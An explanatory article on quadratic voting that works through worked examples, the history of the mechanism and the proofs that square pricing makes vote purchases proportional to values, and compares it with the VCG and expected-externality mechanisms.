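# Quadratic voting: why paying the square of your votes makes voting in proportion to your values an equilibrium

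## What is quadratic voting, and what problem does it address?

Quadratic voting is a rule for making collective decisions. Each person may buy any number of votes for or against a proposal and pays the square of that number, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. The side with more votes wins. The economist Glen Weyl proposed the rule in 2012. He and Steven Lalley later proved that in large groups it leads almost everyone to buy votes in near proportion to how much the outcome is worth to them, so the option with the larger total value almost always wins. The result belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with finding rules that lead self-interested people to an outcome that is good for the group.

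The basic case is a yes-or-no decision that binds everybody, such as whether a street of 100 residents should put up a street light. Economists describe each resident by a single number, her value (u), which is the amount of money she gains if the proposal passes and loses if it fails. Opponents have negative values. Gains and losses are measured from the midpoint between the two outcomes, so changing the outcome is always worth twice the size of u. A resident who would pay up to 6 to have the light therefore has a value of 3. Values are private, meaning that each resident knows her own and can only guess at her neighbours'. Stating values in money makes it possible to add them up, but only by assuming that a unit of money matters equally to everyone, which is a large assumption when some residents are rich and others are poor.

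### What majority rule leaves out

Suppose 40 residents want a light for walking home and value it at +3 each, while the other 60 don't want it shining through their windows and value it at −1 each. The values sum to 120 − 60 = +60, so the utilitarian outcome, the option favoured by the sum of everyone's values, is to put up the light. But under one person, one vote, the proposal fails by 60 to 40.

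Compared with having no light, the light is worth 6 to each supporter, or 240 in all, while each opponent loses 2, or 120 in all. If the supporters paid every opponent 2.5 to accept the light, all 100 residents would be better off than they are without it. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, make the general complaint that one person, one vote gives each voter a single unit of influence on each decision, and so blocks trades in which people give up influence where they care little to gain it where they care a lot.

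The same thing can happen on a larger scale. In an example from *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015), a community votes on a park that would make 10,000 people better off by $100 each and 11,000 people worse off by $2 each. The majority votes it down, and the community loses a net gain of $978,000. Posner and Weyl review the constitutional devices used against this problem, including supermajority rules, separation of powers and judicial review, and conclude that all of them give minorities either too little power or too much. None ties a minority's power to how strongly it cares about the particular decision. Some ancient assemblies came closer, though crudely. The Spartans voted by shouting while judges shut in a nearby house gauged the noise, so a minority that cared enough could outshout the majority.

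A supermajority rule would get the street light installed. *One Man, One Bid* (Goeree and Zhang, 2016) discusses a case with the same proportions, in which 40% of voters favour a change and care three times as much as its opponents. The right rule there is to keep the status quo only if it receives at least 75% of the votes. The street light's sixty opponents would fall short of that. But whoever writes the rule has to know the three-to-one ratio beforehand. In a large group, anyone who also knows which option has the higher expected value can choose it without a vote.

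Voting has more work to do when nobody can tell in advance which side has more at stake. Goeree and Zhang model this by drawing each person's value from a distribution symmetric around zero, and ask how much of the achievable gain majority rule captures, counting a coin toss as zero. In a large electorate the share is the average size of a value divided by the square root of the average squared value:

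E|u| / √E(u²)

If everyone cares equally, the ratio is 1 and majority rule loses nothing. For normally distributed values it is √(2/π), or about 80%. It would be about 88% if strengths of feeling followed the street light example (40% at 3 and 60% at 1) but each person were equally likely to be for or against. The total loss grows without limit as the electorate grows, though Goeree and Zhang also note that the loss per person shrinks to zero. How serious this is depends a good deal on whether one looks at the total loss or the loss per person, and on how closely real values resemble the model's symmetric draws.

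### The rule and its prices

Quadratic voting lets people express strength of feeling by paying for it. The price list for whole votes runs as follows.

| Votes bought | Total price | Price of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 |

Each further vote costs 2 more than the one before, so a little influence is cheap, but adding to a large number of votes is expensive. The reason for using the square, rather than another price that also rises, is an argument about incentives.

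A payment buys its square root in votes, so a payment of 16 buys 4 votes and a payment of 2 buys about 1.41. Fractions are allowed, and they matter more than the whole numbers in the table because most people in a sizable group will want far less than one vote. Half a vote costs 0.25 and a tenth of a vote costs 0.01. We can count votes against the proposal as negative. The square of a negative number is positive, so supporters and opponents pay the same prices. The proposal passes if the sum of all votes is above zero.

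In the street example, suppose that every resident buys 0.1 votes per unit of value. Each supporter buys 0.3 votes and pays 0.09, while each opponent buys 0.1 votes against and pays 0.01. The supporters cast 40 × 0.3 = 12 votes and the opponents 60 × 0.1 = 6, so the street gets the light. Each side's vote count is one tenth of its total value, which is 120 for the supporters and 60 for the opponents.

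The residents have now paid a total of 4.2, and in the usual version of the rule this money returns to them as a rebate. Each person receives the average of what the others paid, which with n voters is the sum of the others' squared votes divided by n − 1. A supporter gets back 4.11 / 99, or about 0.042, for a net payment of about 0.048. An opponent gets back 4.19 / 99, also about 0.042, which is 0.032 more than she paid. No money leaves the group, since each person's payment is split equally among the other 99. The rebate gives a voter no reason to buy a different number of votes, because it depends only on what the others paid, which her own votes do not affect.

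Posner and Weyl describe a slightly different rebate, in which everyone shares the money collected pro rata. If the shares are equal, each of the 100 residents gets back 1% of her own payment. This lowers every price by 1%, so the price is still proportional to the square of the number of votes.

The rebate is small compared with the stakes. An opponent loses 1 when the light goes up and gains about 0.03 on net from the payments, whereas under majority rule she would have gained 1. Goeree and Zhang prove that voters of almost every type are better off under such a scheme than under majority rule, but only for large electorates with symmetric values, and only in expectation before the result is known. This does not mean that the losers of a particular vote will be compensated.

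### What voters know and what they expect

The rule doesn't require residents to buy 0.1 votes per unit of value. The exact rate doesn't matter as long as supporters and opponents buy at roughly the same one. At 0.2, for example, the light would still win, by 24 to 12. But if supporters bought at 0.05 and opponents at 0.1, the vote would tie at 6 to 6, and any wider gap would defeat the light. The case for quadratic voting therefore depends on whether purely self-interested people would arrive at a common rate, which is a question for game theory.

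In the game, each resident knows her own value and the distribution from which everyone's values come. She might know, for instance, that each neighbour has a 40% chance of valuing the light at +3 and a 60% chance of valuing it at −1, but not which neighbours support it or exactly how many do. The light is worth having whenever more than 25 of the hundred residents support it. A strategy is a plan for how many votes to buy at each value a resident might have. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each resident, in which nobody can expect to gain by changing only their own. Even in equilibrium, a resident may well regret her purchase once she sees the tally.

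How many votes a voter buys depends on pivotality, her estimate of the chance that a small extra amount of votes changes the outcome. Suppose an extra hundredth of a vote has a one in a thousand chance of doing so. A supporter who values a change of outcome at 6 should then be willing to pay up to 0.006 for that hundredth, and an opponent who values it at 2 should be willing to pay up to 0.002. If everyone were certain that the tally would be 12 to 6, an extra hundredth of a vote would change nothing and nobody would have a reason to pay for one, so the theory requires voters to be unsure about one another.

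### Where the idea came from

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson argued that no decentralised procedure could be relied on to find the right amount of a public good, because people can gain by misreporting what it is worth to them. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, trace the steps from that argument to quadratic voting. The first was William Vickrey's 1961 work on auctions, which used the principle that people should pay for what their choices cost others. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves applied this principle to public decisions in the 1970s. Under Clarke's version, only people whose reports change the decision pay, and each pays the net loss that the change causes everyone else. On the street of 100, nobody would pay, because the light wins by 60 and no single resident could reverse that.

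Clarke's scheme makes an honest report the best choice whatever the others do. Its weakness is that returning the money it collects to the voters would give them a reason to misreport, because one person's report can affect whether another person pays. In 1979 Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, balanced the budget by charging each person for the expected harm from their report instead of the actual harm. Honesty is then a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker guarantee than Clarke's, and whoever sets the charges has to know what the voters believe about one another.

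Meanwhile, Groves and John Ledyard proposed a scheme in 1977 for choosing the level of a public good, in which a person's charge includes a term that rises with the square of the change they ask for. In a working paper that later authors date to 1979 or 1980, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser gave every citizen the same number of "influence points" to spread over several public goods, and set a citizen's influence on each good equal to the square root of the points spent on it. This is the pricing rule of quadratic voting, applied to choosing quantities. In *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023) trace an older square-root rule to Lionel Penrose in 1946, but that rule sets how many votes an entity should cast given its size and involves no payment for votes.

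Weyl's 2012 working paper, "Quadratic Vote Buying", applied the quadratic rule to yes-or-no decisions. In the same year Goeree and Zhang (2012), in *Electoral Design*, a draft dated 9 July, proposed a bidding scheme with the same ingredients, including a rebate equal to the average of the other voters' payments. Goeree and Zhang wrote in 2016 that Weyl had proposed the quadratic rule independently, and presented their own version as the limit, for large electorates, of the 1979 scheme of Arrow, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet. But Lalley and Weyl wrote in 2018 that they knew of no simple and flexible pricing system for such decisions before their own work. In a footnote they placed Goeree and Zhang's proposal "slightly after" the first draft of their paper and called it narrower in scope.

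In Goeree and Zhang's scheme, a bid of b in an electorate of 2n + 1 people costs b² / (2σ√(πn)), where σ is the standard deviation of values. At that price, a voter in a large electorate does best to bid exactly her value, but the organiser has to know σ to set the price. Under quadratic voting, the organiser charges v² for v votes and doesn't need to know anything about the voters. Voters buy votes in proportion to their values, at a rate that depends on how likely they think a close result is.

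Tideman and Plassmann credit Weyl in 2012 with conjecturing that the rule would work, and Lalley and Weyl in 2014 with showing that it does. Lalley and Weyl kept revising their analysis of the equilibrium, and Eguia and colleagues cite a version from 2019. By then, Posner and Weyl had claimed in a law review that quadratic voting "guarantees outcomes that maximize social welfare", a stronger claim than the theorem supports. In Lalley and Weyl's 2018 summary, the theorem applies when voters' values are drawn independently from a known distribution, and the loss of welfare shrinks as the population N grows, typically in proportion to 1/N. Their short paper of that year also replaced money with "voice credits", giving each voter an equal budget to spend across many decisions, and proved a separate result about why the price should be a square.

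## Why the square and not another price?

A voter deciding how many votes to buy can compare the benefit of buying slightly more with the cost. If the residents of the street again think an extra hundredth of a vote has a one in a thousand chance of changing the outcome, that hundredth is worth 0.006 to a supporter and 0.002 to an opponent. Per vote, pivotality is 0.1, and the marginal benefit is 0.6 for a supporter and 0.2 for an opponent. For a person with value u, the marginal benefit of votes is 2pu, where p is pivotality and 2u is how much changing the outcome is worth to her.

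The marginal cost depends on how many votes a voter already has. Going from v votes to v + 0.01 costs an extra 0.02v + 0.0001, which is about 2v per vote. A supporter with 0.2 votes should buy another hundredth of a vote, because it costs 0.0041 and is worth 0.006 to her. She shouldn't go as far as 0.4 votes, because the last hundredth would cost 0.0079. She does best to stop at 0.3 votes, where the marginal cost of 2 × 0.3 equals her marginal benefit of 0.6. By the same reasoning, an opponent stops at 0.1. These are the same purchases that approved the street light by 12 votes to 6, and voters make them out of self-interest.

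In general a voter stops where

2pu = 2v, so v = pu.

If everyone has the same p, everyone buys p votes per unit of value. The sum of the votes is then p times the sum of the values. Since p is positive, the two sums have the same sign, so the option with the larger total value wins.

The square matters because its derivative, 2v, is proportional to the number of votes. A voter whose marginal benefit is three times as large therefore buys exactly three times as many votes before the marginal cost equals that benefit. If the price were v³, the marginal cost would be 3v². A supporter would then stop at about 0.45 votes and an opponent at about 0.26, so the supporter would buy only 1.7 times as many votes despite caring three times as much.

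A flat price per vote goes wrong in the other direction. *Quadratic Voting: A Pre-Primer* (2018), a blog post, gives the example of votes selling at $3 when casting one is worth $4 to one person and $2 to another. The first might buy quite a few, and the second will buy none. A baker can charge the same for every loaf because each additional loaf is worth less to a customer, who soon has enough. But as long as a voter's own purchases don't change the chance that one more vote decides the outcome, her tenth vote is worth as much to her as her first, so only a rising price will make her stop buying.

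The marginal cost also has to start at zero. If the street charged 0.2v + v², the marginal cost would still be a straight line, 0.2 + 2v, but even a tiny fraction of a vote would cost more than 0.2 per vote. Opponents would buy nothing and supporters would buy 0.2 votes each. Multiplying the whole price by a constant doesn't change which side wins, because everyone's votes shrink or grow by the same factor. At 5v², if pivotality stays the same, everyone buys a fifth as many votes as at v².

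Tideman and Plassmann derive the square differently, starting from Vickrey's principle of charging people for the harm their choices do to others. Suppose a voter reports that a change of outcome is worth X to her. Her report changes the outcome only when the rest of the group prefers the other option by less than X, and the others then lose that margin. If all small margins are equally likely, tripling the report triples the chance that it changes the outcome and also triples the average loss when it does. The expected harm is therefore nine times as large, so a charge equal to the expected harm has to rise with the square of the report. Treating small margins as equally likely amounts to assuming that each extra vote has the same chance of changing the outcome, however many one buys, so both derivations depend on the same approximation.

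### A market for influence

In a February 2015 working paper, Lalley and Weyl frame the argument as a market. Voters in this model want influence, most naturally the chance of changing the outcome in their own direction, and they need votes to get it. The price of influence, P, is the number of votes needed for one unit of influence, which is the inverse of pivotality. On the street, pivotality is 0.1, so P is 1/0.1 = 10. A supporter's 0.3 votes give her an influence of 0.03, or a 3% chance of changing the outcome.

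Price-taking means that each voter treats P as fixed, whatever she buys herself, much as a shopper treats the price of bread. If c(v) is the cost of v votes under whatever rule the group has adopted, she chooses her influence I to make

2uI − c(PI)

as large as possible. In a price-taking equilibrium everyone does this, and the total influence that voters acquire, counting both sides as positive, equals a fixed supply S. The proposal passes if the votes sum to zero or more.

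The street's total is 40 × 0.03 + 60 × 0.01 = 1.8. If only a quarter as much influence were available, its price would double to 20 votes per unit. Everyone would buy half as many votes, and the light would win by 6 to 3. Under quadratic pricing the supply determines how many votes people buy but has no effect on which side wins.

Lalley and Weyl prove that there is exactly one such equilibrium for any values and any suitable pricing rule. As influence becomes more expensive, each voter wants less of it, so total demand falls continuously from infinity when influence is almost free to zero when it is prohibitively expensive. Demand therefore equals supply at exactly one price. The proof requires the marginal cost of votes to rise with each vote bought. Otherwise a small change in P could make voters switch from very large purchases to very small ones, skipping the level at which demand equals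 supply. It also requires an extra dollar to be worth the same to a voter however much money she has. Otherwise price changes could make voters effectively richer or poorer, and several prices might balance the market.

The fixed supply is the odd part of the model. Lalley and Weyl justify it with a result from 2000 by Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, which shows that the average influence of members of a large group is limited. They defend price-taking on similar grounds, since a voter with little influence over the result can hardly affect the chance of a tie. But the model takes S as given, whereas a full account would derive it from what voters know about one another, and Lalley and Weyl call the concept "somewhat ad-hoc". In their 2018 paper they dropped the market and assumed that all voters agree on p. In both versions, a voter buys votes until their marginal cost equals 2pu.

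### From rule by one voter to majority rule

With that condition, one can work out what other prices would do. Suppose v votes cost v to the power x, for some x greater than 1. The marginal cost is x times v to the power x − 1, and a supporter who sets it equal to 2pu buys

v = (2pu / x)^(1/(x − 1)).

An opponent does the same with the size of her value and casts her votes against. The number of votes each voter buys includes the same factor, (2p/x)^(1/(x − 1)), so it cancels when comparing the two sides. The winner is the side with the larger sum after each value's size is raised to the power 1/(x − 1).

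The street has 1.5 opponents of the light for every supporter, but each supporter cares three times as much as an opponent. The light therefore goes up only if each supporter buys more than 1.5 times as many votes as an opponent.

| Price of v votes | Power to which values are raised | Supporter's votes per opponent's vote | Does the light win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| v^1.1 | 10 | 59,049 | Yes |
| v^1.5 | 2 | 9 | Yes |
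| v² | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| v³ | 1/2 | 1.73 | Yes |
| v⁴ | 1/3 | 1.44 | No |
| v^11 | 1/10 | 1.12 | No |

As x falls towards 1, the price approaches a flat rate per vote, and small differences in value produce very large differences in votes. At x = 1.01, the votes a person buys are proportional to the 100th power of their value. If a single opponent valued the light at −3.3 instead of −1, she would buy nearly 14,000 times as many votes as any one supporter and defeat the other 99 residents' combined preference. In the limit, the person with the most intense preference decides alone. Lalley and Weyl point out that Alessandra Casella and other economists found much the same in models where votes sell at a flat price. A familiar objection to letting people trade votes at all is likewise that the keenest special interest would get its way.

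At the other extreme, take x = 100. Buying 0.9 votes then costs less than 0.00003, while buying 1.1 costs nearly 14,000. Almost everyone buys close to one vote, however much they care, and the result approaches one person, one vote. Lalley and Weyl describe the quadratic rule as the best intermediate point between dictatorship and majority rule. This is true only if the aim is the utilitarian outcome, because each value of x is correct for some way of weighting people's values.

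### Why only the square is right for every electorate

In the table, the light goes up under v^1.5, v² and v³, but the exact power matters because whoever sets the price doesn't know which electorate will use it. Lalley and Weyl call a pricing rule robustly efficient if its equilibrium produces the utilitarian outcome for every number of voters, every set of values and every supply of influence. They prove that a rule is robustly efficient if and only if c(v) = kv² for some positive constant k.

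The "if" half is the calculation from the start of the section with k added. Each voter buys u/(kP) votes. Since k and P are positive and the same for everyone, the sum of the votes has the same sign as the total value.

Two small electorates illustrate the "only if" half. In the first, two voters at +8 face five at −3. The values sum to 16 − 15 = +1, so the proposal should pass. In the second, one voter at +8 faces three at −3. The values sum to 8 − 9 = −1, so the proposal should fail. The entries below compare the two sides' votes, supporters first, omitting the common factor.

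| Price of v votes | Two at +8 against five at −3 | One at +8 against three at −3 |
|---|---|---|
| v^1.5 | 128 to 45: passes | 64 to 27: passes (wrong) |
| v² | 16 to 15: passes | 8 to 9: fails |
| v³ | 5.7 to 8.7: fails (wrong) | 2.8 to 5.2: fails |

The two intense supporters in the first electorate buy too few votes under the cubic price, and the lone supporter in the second buys too many under the 1.5-power price. Price-taking is hard to justify with only seven or four voters, but the comparison is the same if each voter represents a million people with the same value.

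Any power between about 1.89 and 2.07 gives the right result in both cases, so they don't single out the square. Larger electorates with closer totals narrow the range. If 300 voters at +8 face 799 at −3, the proposal should pass by 2,400 to 2,397, but it fails under any power above about 2.001. With 801 opponents it should fail, but it passes under any power below about 1.999. Making the totals close enough rules out any given power other than 2.

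A wrong price can produce the wrong result even when the total values for and against a proposal are far apart. At a price of v³, one supporter with a value of +100 loses to eleven opponents at −1 each, by 10 to 11, so the group gives up a net value of 89. At v^1.5, one opponent at −10 defeats 99 supporters at +1 each, by 100 to 99, and the group loses the same net value.

Lalley and Weyl's proof covers prices of any shape. If a price is not a multiple of the square, then at some level of pivotality there is a value u and a multiple m, greater than 1, such that a voter with value m times u does not buy exactly m times as many votes as a voter with value u. If she buys more, a large enough group of voters like her can wrongly outvote a group of voters with value u whose total value is slightly larger. If she buys fewer, a large enough group like hers can wrongly lose even though its own total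 value is slightly larger. A robustly efficient rule has to work for every supply of influence, including one that produces this level of pivotality, so this price fails.

Hylland and Zeckhauser's points scheme was a forerunner of this result. According to Lalley and Weyl, Hylland and Zeckhauser's 1980 paper had voters take the price of influence as fixed while choosing quantities of several public goods, and showed that only quadratic pricing reproduces the standard theorems on the efficiency of competitive markets. Lalley and Weyl extended the argument to yes-or-no decisions and, by using money, to a single decision. Groves and Ledyard's 1977 scheme also used a quadratic charge, but in a model where people know one another's preferences, and in that model many other charges also lead to the best outcome.

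### In large societies, only the price of small purchases matters

Robust efficiency is a demanding standard because the price has to be right for large purchases as well as small ones. But in a large society, an extra vote is very unlikely to change the result, so almost everyone buys only a tiny fraction of a vote, and the price of whole votes hardly affects what they do. Eguia and Xefteris (2021), in *Implementation by vote-buying mechanisms*, work out the consequences using a game in which voters form their own estimates of pivotality. They prove that in equilibrium the ratio between any two voters' pivotalities approaches 1 as the society grows.

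Their result depends on the elasticity of the price, the percentage by which the cost rises when the number of votes rises by 1%. For a price of v^x the elasticity is x at every number of votes. For other prices it varies, and what counts is the value it approaches as the number of votes goes to zero, which they write as κ. The theorem covers smooth prices that treat both sides alike, charge nothing for zero votes and have κ greater than 1. For almost every distribution of voters, as the society grows, the probability approaches 1 that the winner is the side with the larger sum of

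(willingness to pay)^(1/(κ − 1)).

When money is worth the same to everyone, willingness to pay is proportional to value, and κ = 2 gives the utilitarian outcome.

The formula is the one for power prices with κ in place of x, but it applies to many more prices. One example is v² + v³. Its marginal cost is not a straight line, so Lalley and Weyl's theorem excludes it. But the cubic term adds only 1% to the cost at a hundredth of a vote, and only 0.1% at a thousandth. The elasticity approaches 2 as v approaches 0, so a large enough society would almost always choose as it would under the square. Eguia and Xefteris give a stranger example, a price built from a cosine and a logarithm. In a society of 10,000 or more, where each person has a one in four chance of a value near +10 and otherwise has a value near −1, the utilitarian outcome wins under this price with a probability above 99.5%. The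 probability is above 99.9% under the quadratic price and below 0.01% under majority rule.

The two theorems show that only the square works at every level of pivotality, but that any price that behaves enough like the square near zero works almost always in very large groups. The square is still the natural choice because it is the simplest of these prices and the one that doesn't rely on purchases being tiny.

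Eguia and Xefteris illustrate the effect of elasticity under power prices with a society in which a quarter of the voters favour a proposal and care ten times as much about it as the three quarters who oppose it. The proposal passes if each supporter counts for more than three opponents. This requires 10^(1/(κ − 1)) to be greater than 3, which means an elasticity below about 3.1. The proposal passes narrowly under a cubic price, which gives each supporter the weight of √10, or about 3.16, opponents, but fails under a fourth-power price, which lowers that weight to about 2.15.

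Eguia and Xefteris also prove a converse, that in large societies prices of this kind can produce only rules in this family or rules that almost always agree with a member of it. The price can therefore adjust only how heavily intensity counts against numbers, which a community chooses by setting the elasticity. If it wants willingness to pay to count to the power ρ, it needs an elasticity of (1 + ρ)/ρ, which is 3 for square roots, 2 for plain sums and 1.5 for squares.

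Convergence can be slow. In their online appendix, Eguia and Xefteris compute equilibria for societies where each person has a one in four chance of gaining from a proposal and otherwise loses 1. Under the quadratic price, a large society should pass the proposal if the gain is 4 and reject it if the gain is 2. With 200 voters, the expected outcome occurs about 82% of the time when the gain is 4 and 86% when it is 2. With 4,000 voters, both figures rise to about 99%. Under the price v^1.5, the side with the larger sum of squared values should win, but when the gain is 2 this happens only 91.5% of the time, even with 4,000 voters. Much of the shortfall comes from the model's partly random rule for declaring a winner. A side that leads by two votes still has a 12% chance of losing, and leads of about that size are common in small societies.

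A price with the right elasticity isn't enough if taking part also requires a fixed amount of time or money from everyone, however few votes they buy. In a large society most people want only a few hundredths of a vote, which isn't worth the trouble, and Eguia and Xefteris find that only those willing to pay the most take part.

### The shared pivotality

The step from v = pu to the utilitarian outcome requires p, the probability that an extra vote will change the outcome, to be the same for everybody. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) restates Lalley and Weyl's uniqueness result with this condition: the quadratic price is the only optimal one, assuming that voters agree on p.

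They don't have to be right about it, since a shared mistake changes everyone's purchases in the same proportion. Eguia and Xefteris find that their theorem still holds when voters have different beliefs, as long as those beliefs are unrelated to what the voters want and can afford.

Differences in belief are a problem when they divide supporters from opponents. The street light loses if its supporters buy votes at less than half the opponents' rate. They would do so if they thought the light was sure to go up and put pivotality at 0.04, while opponents expected a close contest and put it at 0.1. If neighbours' values are correlated, a resident's own value is evidence about everyone else's, so supporters and opponents can reasonably reach different estimates of how close the vote will be.

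Independent values remove that source of disagreement, but Lalley and Weyl (2014) show in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* that pivotality still differs between voters in equilibrium. In large groups, it is nearly the same for all voters except, in some cases, those with the most extreme values.

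## What does it mean to call quadratic voting truthful?

When pivotality is nearly the same for almost everyone, almost everyone buys votes nearly in proportion to her value. Goeree and Zhang use "truthful" to describe the equilibrium that large electorates approach, but economists use this word for several different properties.

Dominant-strategy truthfulness, or strategy-proofness, means that a person does best by reporting her true value, whatever anybody else reports. Bayesian truthfulness is weaker. It means that an honest report gives her the highest expected payoff if the others are honest too and she knows only the distribution of their values. Quadratic voting has neither property, but in large groups people buy votes approximately in proportion to their values. In the 2018 version of *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl prove this for a balanced electorate, where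 the average value is zero. As the electorate grows, the largest percentage difference between any voter's votes per unit of value and the common rate shrinks to zero. Exceptions among voters with extreme values arise only in lopsided electorates.

A ballot in quadratic voting is a number of votes, not a report of value. The organiser can't tell whether a resident who buys 0.3 votes values the street light at 3 and puts pivotality at 0.1, or values it at 6 and puts pivotality at 0.05. If everyone buys at the same rate, a tally of 12 to 6 shows that the supporters' total value is twice the opponents'. That is enough to choose the right option, though the totals could be 120 and 60 or 1,200 and 600. Tideman and Plassmann mention an earlier scheme with the same feature, Thompson's insurance mechanism of 1966, but it works only if voters dislike risk.

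Some limits on how a voter should vote hold whatever the others do. Buying votes against her own side costs her money and can only hurt her, so she is always honest about which side she favours. She should also never pay more than changing the outcome is worth to her, which, as Lalley and Weyl note, limits her to √(2|u|) votes. That is 2 votes for a value of 2 and about 11 for a value of 60. Within that limit, the best number of votes depends on what she expects the others to do.

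### A voter who knows the others' total

Suppose a voter learns before buying that everyone else's votes sum to −3. The proposal will fail unless she buys just over 3 votes, at a cost of just over 9. She will buy either that many or none, since any other number would waste money. If her value is 2, changing the outcome is worth only 4 to her, so she buys none. If her value is 6, the change is worth 12, so she buys the votes. If her value is 60, the change is worth 120, but she still buys just over 3 votes, the same number as when her value is 6. If her value is −60, she buys none because the proposal is already failing.

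Proportional voting would be a mistake for all of them. At 0.1 votes per unit of value, the voter with a value of 60 would pay 36 for a result she could have gotten for 9. The others would pay for votes that don't change the result.

Now suppose she thinks the others' total is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10. Each vote she adds, up to ten, raises her side's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. Pivotality is therefore 0.05 for each of those votes, and she does best to buy 0.05 votes per unit of value.

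| Voter's value | Votes if she knows the others' total is −3 | Votes if any total from −10 to 10 is equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | just over 3 | 0.3 |
| 60 | just over 3 | 3 |
| −60 | 0 | 3 against |

Voters buy votes in proportion to their values because this uncertainty is evenly spread, and they do so only within the range it covers. At the same rate, a voter with a value of 300 would buy 15 votes, but ten already make her side certain to win, so she stops at ten. Voters also need to be uncertain in roughly the same way. If a few saw a reliable count of everyone else's purchases, they would buy either exactly what they needed to win or nothing, while the rest would still buy in proportion to their values. Publishing a running tally during the vote would give late voters this advantage.

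### Charging for actual harm

Clarke's scheme, which economists call the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, makes honesty a dominant strategy. Anyone whose report changes the outcome pays an amount equal to the net loss the change causes the others.

If three neighbours value a gate across their shared path at +6, −2 and −1 and report those values, the sum is +3 and the gate goes up. Without the supporter's report, the sum would be −3 and there would be no gate. The two opponents lose 6 in total from the change, twice their combined value of 3, so the supporter pays 6. She gains 12 from the change. Neither opponent pays, because neither opponent's report changes the outcome.

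The supporter's report determines whether she gets the gate, but it doesn't affect the price. If her value were 60, she would still pay 6, so she would gain nothing by exaggerating. If her value were 2, an honest report would leave the path without a gate. To get one, she would have to report more than 3 and pay 6 for a change worth 4 to her. In general, if the others' reports sum to −T, she can change the outcome at a price of 2T. The change is worth 2u to her, so it is worth more than the price exactly when u is greater than T, which is also when an honest report brings it about. This holds whether or not the others have been honest, so she would gain nothing by learning their total beforehand, whereas under quadratic voting she would.

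When everyone reports honestly, VCG always selects the utilitarian outcome, whatever the size of the group, which quadratic voting doesn't guarantee. However, VCG's payments can't simply go back to the voters. Suppose the two opponents split the supporter's payment and get 3 each. The opponent with a value of −2 could then report −4. The gate would still go up, since 6 is more than 5, but the supporter would owe 10 and each opponent would get 5. To keep the reports honest, the organiser has to destroy the money or send it outside the group.

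That loss can cancel the gain from using quadratic voting. Majority rule would have rejected the gate by two votes to one. Putting it up raises the three neighbours' total payoff from −3 to +3, but they lose the supporter's payment of 6, so as a group they end up no better off than under majority rule. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, writes that the money destroyed can often exceed the gain over simple rules such as majority rule.

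No rebate removes the problem completely. Tideman and Plassmann cite Green and Laffont's 1977 proof that every efficient mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy belongs to a single family described by Groves, and Walker's 1980 proof that such a mechanism cannot guarantee a balanced budget. In 1997 Bailey proposed paying each person a share of what the organiser would have collected without her, which her own report can't affect. These shares rarely add up to the actual revenue, so a small surplus or deficit usually remains. Eguia and colleagues describe another approach, in which one member stays out of the vote and receives all the payments. This balances the budget, and in a large group the missing report seldom matters, but people must still be able to make large payments.

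Most people in a large group would pay nothing under VCG, but an unlucky few could owe almost as much as changing the outcome is worth to them. Weyl points out that voters would need to have that money ready. Under quadratic voting, a voter knows what her votes cost when she buys them, and in a large group the cost is typically tiny. Two colluding voters can also easily exploit VCG.

### Charging for expected harm

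The expected-externality mechanism, proposed in 1979 by Arrow and by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, charges each person for the expected harm of her report, whether or not it changes the outcome. To set the charges, the organiser needs the density of the others' total, which is the chance per unit of value that the total falls near a given number. If every total from −10 to 10 is equally likely, the density there is 0.05.

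A supporter who reports r changes the outcome if the others' total is between −r and 0. When the total is −t, the change costs the others 2t. Writing f for the density, the expected harm is

h(r) = ∫₀^r 2t f(−t) dt.

Raising the report slightly above r increases the charge at a rate of 2r f(−r). It also increases her chance of changing the outcome at a rate of f(−r), which is worth 2u f(−r) to her. The density f(−r) cancels when we compare the two, so the gain exceeds the added charge only while r is below u, and she does best to report exactly u. The same reasoning applies to opponents and to any distribution of values, as long as the others are honest and the organiser's density matches the voters' beliefs.

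With a density of 0.05, the charge is 0.05r², so a supporter who reports 6 pays 1.8. Her charge doesn't depend on anyone else's report, so the organiser can return it to the other voters, as in quadratic voting. But whether honest reporting is best for her now depends on what she knows. If she finds out that the others' total is −3, she can report just over 3 and pay 0.45 instead of 1.8. A person with a value of 2 could do the same, paying 0.45 for a change that is worth 4 to her but leaves the others 6 worse off.

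The greater practical problem is that the organiser has to know f. Eguia and colleagues point out that a group using the mechanism for a series of decisions would need a well-informed and well-meaning planner to reset the charges before each one. Weyl notes that the payments are not well defined when voters are unsure of the distribution itself.

### Why the honest charge is nearly quadratic

With a constant density of 0.05 the charge is exactly quadratic, as in Tideman and Plassmann's derivation of the square. In a large balanced electorate this is nearly true even when values have some other distribution. The others' total spreads so widely around zero that its density hardly changes over the small range in which one person's report could matter. Replacing f(−t) in the formula with f(0), the density of a tie, gives

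h(r) ≈ f(0) r².

Goeree and Zhang use the central limit theorem to obtain f(0), since the sum of many independent values is approximately normal. If there are 2n other voters and each value has a standard deviation of σ, the density of a tie is 1 / (2σ√(πn)), which is the coefficient in their bidding scheme. Their price is therefore close to the expected harm of an honest bid. Tideman and Plassmann's formula has half this coefficient only because they define a person's value as the whole difference between the two outcomes.

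Consider 101 residents whose values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2. For any one resident, the total of the other hundred has a standard deviation of 20. Its density is about 0.02 at zero, where the others tie, and only about 1% lower at −3. If the resident reports 3, the simple formula charges 0.18, which is within about half a percent of the exact expected harm.

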